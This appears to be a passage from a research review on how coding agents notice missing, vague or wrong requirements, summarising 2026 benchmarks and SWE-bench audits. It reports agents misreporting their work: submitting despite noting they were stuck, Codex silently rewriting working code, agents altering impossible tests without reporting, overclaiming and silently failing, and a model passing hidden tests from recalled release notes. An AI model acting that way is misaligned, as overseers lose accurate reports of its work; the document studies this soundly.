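*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps in the information they are given. It has 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries. People created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it vague or making it contradictory. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop must be. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies a missing fact only if the question is about that gap. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or by searching the files.

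GPT-5.3 Codex completed 86% of the database tasks in at least one of three runs when it had all the information, but only 5% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked about only 14% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but that fell to 11% when it had only the task description and couldn't look at the database. Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts exploring. This is compatible with the finding in *SWE-Clar* that agents did best when they asked all their questions before coding, because an agent can read the code or data first, then ask, and only then start writing.

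Agents that notice a gap don't always ask about it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a gap matters, so Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this by experiment. They removed details from tasks in the three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues also used, then ran agents several times on each altered task without help. They called a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if only some failed, and benign if all succeeded. Asking about a benign gap wastes the user's time. The labels depend on the agents, though, since one model may easily infer a detail that another gets wrong.

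The same study suggests that vague wording can be harder for agents to notice than a missing detail. When the researchers replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes alerted them to the gap. For the shop, "refund the full amount" might therefore be riskier than no rule.

Agents that do ask may ask poor questions. The most common fault in *LHAW* was packing several questions into one. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Older agents could already ask good questions when the test called for them. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems and scored the questions in the agents' replies. GPT-5-Coder covered 87% of the key points in its first reply. But every problem had something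 missing, so the test couldn't penalise agents for asking when nothing was missing.

Finally, an agent has to use the answer it gets. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 480 software projects from vague product descriptions, with a simulated user who could reveal the hidden requirements. Agents that recovered more requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was retaining the clarified requirements and turning them into a working project.

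### Letting the model decide when to ask

The simplest method, direct prompting, gives the model the requirements and tells it that it can either ask a question or write the code, with no check on its decision.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents notice missing requirements, using 500 problem reports from open-source projects. They had GPT-4o write a short version of each report that left out most of the detail, then gave agents either the full or the short version. A good agent would ask questions about the short reports but not the full ones. The neutral prompt allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, while the strong prompt stated that asking was critical to success.

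| Model | Neutral prompt: short reports with no question | Neutral prompt: full reports with a needless question | Strong prompt: short reports with no question | Strong prompt: full reports with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

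These models are all out of date, so the percentages do not describe current ones. The table still shows why asking more often is not enough. The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures.

Newer products also depend heavily on their instructions. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, completed 7% of the tasks with its default settings and 53% with tuned instructions and an extra tool for asking questions. The same kind of tuning raised the completion rate of Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded to being told that it must ask or fail, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

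That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer. In a real company, the code often contains the answer, and an agent that isn't allowed to infer anything from the code would be exhausting to work with.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, tested direct prompting on smaller problems. They took 419 programming exercises and deleted one to three pieces of information from each. Every deletion has a matching key question, and the model gets the deleted text if it asks that question. The main score rewards asking early. A key question on turn i earns

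1 / log₂(i + 1)

points, so it earns 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The total is then divided by the most the model could have earned in the turns it used, up to the number of key questions. A model that asks one good question and stops therefore gets full marks even if two gaps remain.

Even on this generous measure, the best of the six models, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged only 0.30. The models were fairly good at asking about units and decimal places, but rarely asked how to break ties or in what order to apply updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score stayed at 0.12 when it was allowed to reason at length before answering.

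The researchers also report that performance drops sharply when an exercise has several gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the key question in 27% of the exercises with one gap, and asked both key questions in 8% of those with two. But if it had a 27% chance of noticing each gap independently, it would ask both questions about 7% of the time, so a second gap doesn't seem to have made the first harder to notice.

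### Asking where programs disagree

A model may fill a gap in the requirements differently each time, even when it doesn't detect the gap. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) uses this variation. It has the model write several programs from the same requirements and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the requirements may allow more than one reading, so the model writes a question about the difference. If the outputs all match, it goes ahead without asking a question.

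For an order with £50 of goods and a £5 delivery charge, some programs might refund £50 and others £55. The model would then ask whether "full amount" includes delivery. This automates the two-builder test for ambiguity from *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* and applies it before anyone relies on the code.

Disagreement can also come from a coding mistake, as it did in the missile-defence programs. If one program omits a delivery charge that is in the specification, the shop's owner gets a question that the specification already answers. And if none of the programs handles gift cards, they will all agree, so the model won't generate a question about them.

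### Testing whether the answer would change the program

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, deal with the coding mistakes by starting from a question instead of a disagreement. Their method works as follows:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds, merging duplicates, and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with what the program must do, and questions that the requirements already answer. To drop one as already answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
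3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it.
5. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input.
6. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that an earlier answer has settled.

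In the shop example, the programs that include delivery refund £55 and the others refund £50, so the question is kept. If one program in the first group forgets the delivery charge, that group's result is still £55 because the other two form a majority.

The researchers tested *CONTRA* on the ClarifyCodeBench exercises and on 80 complete ones, where any question is unnecessary. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that match a key question it hadn't already asked. Recall is the share of all the key questions that the agent asks. F1 combines the two:

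F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high F1 by asking about everything, which would give it low precision, or by asking only one safe question, which would give it low recall. The table gives averages over four models and includes Ask-or-Assume, in which a second agent reviews the first agent's decision about whether to ask.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
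|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions did not ask about the right thing. *CONTRA* asked roughly twice as many of the key questions as direct prompting did, with slightly better precision. It still missed 62% of the key questions, and more than half of the questions it asked matched none of them.

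The better questions barely improved the programs. With GPT-5.5, recall rose from 15% under direct prompting to 37% under *CONTRA*, but the share of correct programs only rose from 62.5% to 64.6%, which could be chance. One reason may be that some of the deleted details didn't need a question. In one exercise, a program removes cards from a stack of 100 in at most 100 steps, and the deleted sentence says that the stack never runs out, which follows from the numbers. In another, the researchers deleted an example but kept the sentence asking for the shortest answer, and the model's program gave a longer one. Fang and colleagues present both as failures caused by missing information, but they look more like implementation defects. A model that doesn't ask about such gaps gets a lower recall score, even though not asking may be good judgment. Models may also remember some of the original exercises,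 which are public.

The test in step 5 can show that two answers lead to different outputs, but not that the user cares which one they get. It would also miss questions about speed or security, since programs with the same output can differ in both. Writing six programs per question is practical for a short exercise but probably not for a large repository. However, a version that checks each question only just before asking it made 66 to 96% fewer checks.

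### Do more capable models notice more?

Older results suggest that noticing gaps in requirements is largely a separate skill from coding. Qwen 3 Coder matched Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary coding tasks but never asked a question in *Ambig-SWE*'s detection test. In the *CONTRA* experiments, GPT-5.5 under direct prompting asked hardly more of the key questions than the much smaller GPT-5-mini (15% against 14%), although it was better at avoiding needless ones (59% of its questions were on target, compared with 21%).

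Results for newer models are much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard lists 41 systems, nearly all tested in the same harness. The scores appear to be the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56% |
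| Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |

This is strong evidence that agents have become better at asking for missing requirements. The tasks were designed to be impossible to pass without filling every gap, and models went from failing nearly all of them to completing more than three quarters. The scores should only be compared within this list, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher here than in the original paper.

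General capability can't fully explain the scores. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the weaker models in *SWE-Clar*, scores 24 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the four strongest systems in *SWE-Shift*. Instructions also matter. GPT-5.5 scores 40% here, but its scores in Codex ranged from 7% to 53%.

Some developers may also have trained their models to ask about missing information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues showed that such training can work. They rewarded a small open model for each question that identified a gap and penalised it for each irrelevant one, and the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also measures which kinds of missing information affect success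 and bases the training on that. Two thirds of the leaderboard's tasks are public, and if developers have done similar training, its scores partly reflect practice at this kind of test.

An agent can also score 77% while missing many gaps. A task has 3.8 gaps on average, and the agent gets three tries. If its code were always right, and gaps and tries were independent, it would need to fill only about 78% of the gaps in each try to reach that score. Someone who ran the agent once would then get everything they wanted less than half the time.

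### What a question costs

Pu and colleagues list three costs of asking: it interrupts someone, the work may stop until they reply, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. A question is worth asking if

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop's agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong about gift cards, and that a wrong guess would take ten hours to fix after launch. Guessing would then lead to three hours of rework on average, so the agent should ask even if the owner needs half an hour to answer. If it is unsure about the colour of a button, which it could change in a minute, it should just pick one. Agents have made guessing more sensible by making rework faster, but only where somebody will see a wrong guess before it does harm. The rule also requires the agent to estimate how likely it is to be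 wrong, and an agent that hasn't noticed a gap in effect puts that chance at zero.

*LHAW* tested whether agents respond to the burden of asking by varying how the user was described. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 300 runs of short tasks with each description. The last column shows how much more of each task it completed, on average, when it could ask questions.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking (percentage points) |
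|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions brought most of the benefit. The next 62 added 6.6 points, and the last 80 added 2.3. A single sentence about the user's time changed the agent's behaviour, so people who delegate work should probably include one.

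Models also differed in how much each question helped them. On the same short tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points in tasks completed, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. In code repair, though, asking freely helped. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its completion rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues found a similar spread, from no questions to questions in about half of the sessions.

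The most annoying questions are those the agent could have answered itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V2 got the user to tell them which files to change in about 30% of cases, although they could have found the files by searching. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12%. It usually explored the code first and then asked how the program should behave, which a user is more likely to know. It got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

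An agent can also make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that does this once the code is finished. It compares the request with the changes and lists what the request left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have done. In 40 small tasks, 44% of the decisions the plugin listed were missing from the agent's own account of its work. One example is a request to add support for the Brotli compression format. The agent reported success, but Brotli needed a newer version of another package than the project required, so some users would not have got Brotli support.

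A list like this doesn't interrupt anyone, and the owner can read it later. But by then the agent has already built on its guesses, and someone still has to read the list.

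## Can agents notice that a requirement is wrong or too narrow?

An agent can notice that a specification has no rule for gift cards. A wrong rule is harder to notice because it looks plausible and leaves no gap, so the agent needs evidence against it. Suppose the shop's specification gives customers 14 days to claim a refund, but the owner meant 30. Four kinds of evidence could reveal a mistake like this.

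| Evidence | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|
| Another requirement | The draft help page promises customers 30 days. |
| The existing code | The software already sends a reminder on day 25 that the refund window is about to close. |
| General knowledge | The specification gives customers 14 minutes, which no shop would want. |
| Somebody's reaction | The owner tries the new page with a 20-day-old order and objects when it refuses a refund. |

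If nothing else mentions the refund window, only the owner's reaction can reveal that 14 days is wrong, because it is an ordinary length. A second shop could have the same documents and code but an owner who does want 14 days. An agent would see the same things in both shops, so however skilled it was, it would have no basis for objecting in only one of them.

The agent could ask both owners to confirm the number, but a long specification contains hundreds of details like this. The agent would probably do better to show the owners a few borderline cases, such as a refused refund on a 20-day-old order. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the rule behind it.

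Requirements that are too narrow are sometimes easier to spot, because the agent may know another solution that would work. For example, the requirement "Refund through the card company's instant service" looks odd if the order records include bank transfers. But the owner might have a contract with the card company, and the agent can't rule that out by reading the code.

### Subgoals without their purpose

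A planner might tell an agent only to "refuse refunds after 14 days". If the planner also passed on the owner's reason, that customers should have a full month to try the goods, the agent could see that the instruction conflicts with it. Leaving out the purpose therefore removes evidence that the instruction is wrong. But the purpose has to be specific enough to contradict the instruction, and "treat customers fairly" is consistent with a limit of either 14 or 30 days. A planner who misheard the owner may also get the purpose wrong.

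For *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), Castro, Schuchert and colleagues wrote a detailed guide for agents that build a simulation of a device for converting carbon dioxide. The guide required particular numerical components and labelled them as ways to make the program faster. The agents replaced two of them with simpler alternatives and recorded their reasons, and the replacements were at least as fast. The requirement was too narrow, and the label gave the agents a way to judge that. The researchers didn't test a guide without the label, so the case illustrates how a stated purpose can help but doesn't prove that it made the difference.

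Dividing up the work can also hide contradictions. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted four contradictions in a contract. In one, a clause sent all disputes to arbitration while another sent termination disputes to a court in Tokyo. It reports that the model Grok-4 flagged two of the four when it worked alone, but in a run where several agents shared the review, their final report flagged none. This supports part of the argument, but the comparison changed how the work was organised, not whether the agents knew its purpose. It also used a contract, and code might give agents more chances to run into a contradiction.

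### Agents that see a conflict and carry on

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) separated noticing a bad requirement from reporting it and acting on it. Many projects contain an instruction file that lists conventions for agents to follow. People rarely update these files, so a file may still include a convention the team has abandoned.

The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the file and the code disagreed, for example about whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal numbers. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project, which required choosing between the two conventions four or five times. In half of the 320 runs, the user's instructions included an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the code if it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each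 inconsistency.

| Agent | Extra sentence? | Runs that reported the conflict | Choices that followed the code | Runs that rewrote existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 79 of 80 | 7.5% | 0 |
| Codex | No | 2 of 80 | 0.8% | 20 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 80 of 80 | 94.4% | 0 |
| Codex | Yes | 80 of 80 | 88.3% | 0 |

Without the extra sentence, Claude Code nearly always noticed and reported the conflict, but 86% of its choices still followed the outdated file. Codex hardly ever mentioned the conflict, but it must sometimes have noticed it, because in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Someone who read only Codex's reports would have greatly underestimated how often it noticed the conflict.

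Xu and Wu think the agents obeyed the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text in that output can't take control of the agent. The results fit this explanation, but the extra sentence both ranked the two sources and asked for a report, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for a report alone would have made Codex report more conflicts.

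The file was the outdated source in every project. But a team that has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code would want agents to follow the file. The extra sentence would then give the wrong result, although the agent's report would let somebody correct it. If nobody is available to decide, following the written instruction and reporting the conflict is defensible, much more so than rewriting nine files without mentioning it, as Codex typically did in those 20 runs.

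### Requests based on a false premise

A request can also be wrong because it describes a problem that no longer exists. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports from open-source projects after applying the developers' own fixes, so the right response was to leave the program alone. Five models made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases, sometimes after recognising that somebody had already fixed the bug.

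The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. They also tested these models on 150 tasks where a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the code, so leaving it alone was a mistake.

| Instructions | Bug fixed: Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | Bug fixed: GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone | Bad fix: Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | Bad fix: GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
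| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents that they could leave the code alone sharply reduced needless changes, but it also made them leave more broken code unchanged. The instruction made them more passive without making them better at telling false reports from true ones. Even without special instructions, both models left the code alone more often when the fix was bad than when it was good. The tasks with bad fixes were harder, which explains some of this, but agents that reliably checked whether the bug still existed would have shown the opposite pattern. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correctly leaving fixed code alone rose only from 61.5%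 to 65.8%.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found much the same trade-off when users complained about code that worked. Ordinary agents edited the source files after more than half of these mistaken complaints. But when given rules to stand firm, a model ignored 54 to 70% of valid bug reports about unfinished work. A better method was for the agent to record, before replying to the user, which requirements it had tested. This cut needless edits by 38 to 60%, and one model still attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. Eleven reports is a small sample, but the method is sensible because it gives the agent evidence about each requirement instead of a general tendency to agree or refuse.

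*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test, in which a simulated user asked agents ten times in a row to tidy up code that was already clean, without ever giving a reason. Agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and asked for a concrete goal in 61% of those. All five models kept editing, and some resumed after declaring the work finished. Most real users would presumably stop sooner or explain what they wanted, so the test shows how far agents will go under pressure more than how often the problem occurs.

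### Silent repairs and silent failures

An agent may also correct a mistake without mentioning it. In one test from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), models had to check a mathematical proof with a defective step. The models that approved the proof had restated the step correctly, supplying the condition that the standard argument needs. They may have recognised a familiar argument and never checked the step as written.

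An agent that silently repairs a requirement can produce good software, but the error stays in the specification, and the next agent may follow it literally. The repair may also be wrong. Suppose the shop's agent reads "refund within 14 minutes" and builds a 14-day window. If the owner meant 30 days, the agent has replaced an obvious mistake with one that nobody is likely to notice.

People can't rely on agents showing signs of trouble when instructions are bad, either. *SPRING-5* (2026) gave agents tools with defective documentation. In the larger of two groups of sessions, 54% of the 1,597 wrong answers came with no error message, refusal or retry. The researchers had designed some defects to fail silently, but these weren't always the ones that did.

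Asking a model to review a specification directly may help, though it isn't reliable enough to replace a person. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models judged whether each of 405 specifications written by other models contained an error. They agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 64% of the time and flagged too many errors. The researchers suggest using models to pick out specifications for people to check.

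### Proving that a description and a test conflict

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for conflicts before an agent starts coding. Agents that receive an impossible test often change the test or write code just to satisfy it, without reporting the conflict. *SpecGuard* uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and works as follows:

1. One agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour in Lean.
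2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or correcting them.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that each test's inputs go into the first agent's specification.
4. Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the tests.

If it does, Lean can certify that

there is no program f such that Spec(f) and Test(f) both hold

where Spec is the translated description and Test the translated tests. In one task, a description required years to have four digits, while the altered test expected year 1 to appear as "001". No program can produce both "0001" and "001".

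The researchers altered a test in each of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the description, and measured false alarms on the unaltered tasks. The last row of the table shows a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the description, code and tests in five separate attempts, and the majority verdict counted.

| Method and model | Conflicts detected | Conflicts proved | Conflicts wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
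|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Simple verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | – | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, the simple verdict detected slightly more conflicts than *SpecGuard* and raised fewer false alarms. *SpecGuard*'s advantage is that it usually marked the conflicts it missed as "inconclusive", so a person knows where to look, while the simple verdict confidently cleared all the ones it missed. If a company held back every task that *SpecGuard* marked as a conflict or inconclusive, it would catch about 92% of the bad tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, but also delay about 24% of the good ones.

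Whether the alarms are worth checking depends on how common conflicts are. If 100 of a company's 1,000 tasks contained a conflict, *SpecGuard* with Claude Fable 5 would flag about 73 of them, along with 36 tasks without a conflict, so about two thirds of the alarms would be correct. If only ten tasks contained a conflict, most alarms would be false.

A Lean proof is also reliable only if the task was translated into Lean accurately. Of 60 proofs the researchers checked by hand, 52 faithfully represented the task, two were weak and six were spurious. One of the proofs never used the test's expected result. *SpecGuard* did less well on 22 real conflicts from GitHub, where it found nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. This may be because real conflicts are messier than a test with one altered value.

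*SpecGuard* treats the description as correct. If a shop's owner wanted customers to have 30 days for returns, the description gave 30 days, and a test expected a refusal on day 20, it could prove the conflict and would correctly attribute the error to the test. If the analyst had mistakenly written 14 days and the tester had correctly used 30, it could still find the conflict but would wrongly attribute the error to the test. If both had written 14 days, there would be no conflict to find.

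### Building from the specification to find its errors

For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) needed accurate specifications for 165 finished open-source applications, so they had agents write first drafts from the existing tests. One agent then built a program from each draft, and another wrote tests from the same draft. The researchers ran the new program against the original tests, and the new tests against the original program.

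A separate agent decided whether each failure came from the specification or from the agent that had worked from it. To attribute a failure to a contradiction in the specification, it had to quote the relevant sentence word for word and run the original program to confirm the real behaviour. If the specification was only vague or didn't cover the behaviour, the agent recorded that separately. Another agent then corrected the specification, and the cycle repeated until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the new tests.

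This is more informative than the two-builder test for ambiguity, because the original program shows which side is right. The shop has no such program when it builds a new refund feature, so the owner would have to settle each disagreement.

The original program also limits what the method can find. If the program contains a mistake, the corrected specification will accurately describe that mistake. The cycle can also make requirements too narrow, because it adds detail until other agents can reproduce the original behaviour. In a final manual check, Egashira and colleagues found 20 specifications that gave the exact line of source code where an error should occur. Users would have no reason to care about the line number, and almost any new program would violate the requirement.

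The tests that agents write are another weak point, since tests that skip a requirement can't reveal that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5 did best of the six models in the study, and 96% of its tests were valid, but together they caught only 55.5% of the faults the researchers had planted in the programs.

Chacón Sartori also looked for problems with a program that checked whether two separately written halves of a class fitted together. It found an average of 1.0 conflict per task with full specifications and 1.6 when the specifications gave only function names and inputs. A conflict under a bare specification was a good sign that the specification lacked detail. But the program checks only the code's structure, not what it does.

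### Narrow requirements in popular benchmarks

The best-documented real cases of narrow requirements come from the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks taken from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early review in which 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In one task, a user reported that a program ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on later, in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

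Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings, so these shares are probably too high. It then chose 500 tasks in which none of the three had found a serious problem and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore flawed, even though three people had approved each task. An article from the research group Epoch AI calls the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but the group's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

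The audit suggests that repeated failure by a capable model is a useful sign of a bad requirement. Reviewers who read the tasks in advance had missed problems that became clear when people examined why working solutions failed. But the sign isn't conclusive. The engineers found no serious flaw in about 40% of the audited tasks, and agents can make the same coding mistake, as they did in the missile-defence experiment.

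OpenAI initially recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 being judged broken. Human engineers reviewing the same 286 tasks judged 249 broken. The other 445 tasks did not get the same detailed review, so some may have undetected flaws.

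This is good evidence that agents can help find narrow requirements when asked to look. The investigating agents could see the tests and other models' failed attempts, which an agent doing the task does not see. The investigating agents were also more likely than the engineers to overlook tests that checked too little. The engineers identified weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review.

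A model can score well on a flawed benchmark without objecting to the flaws. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes and expected the hidden tests to check for it. Its solution passed, and nobody could tell from the score that the description was incomplete.
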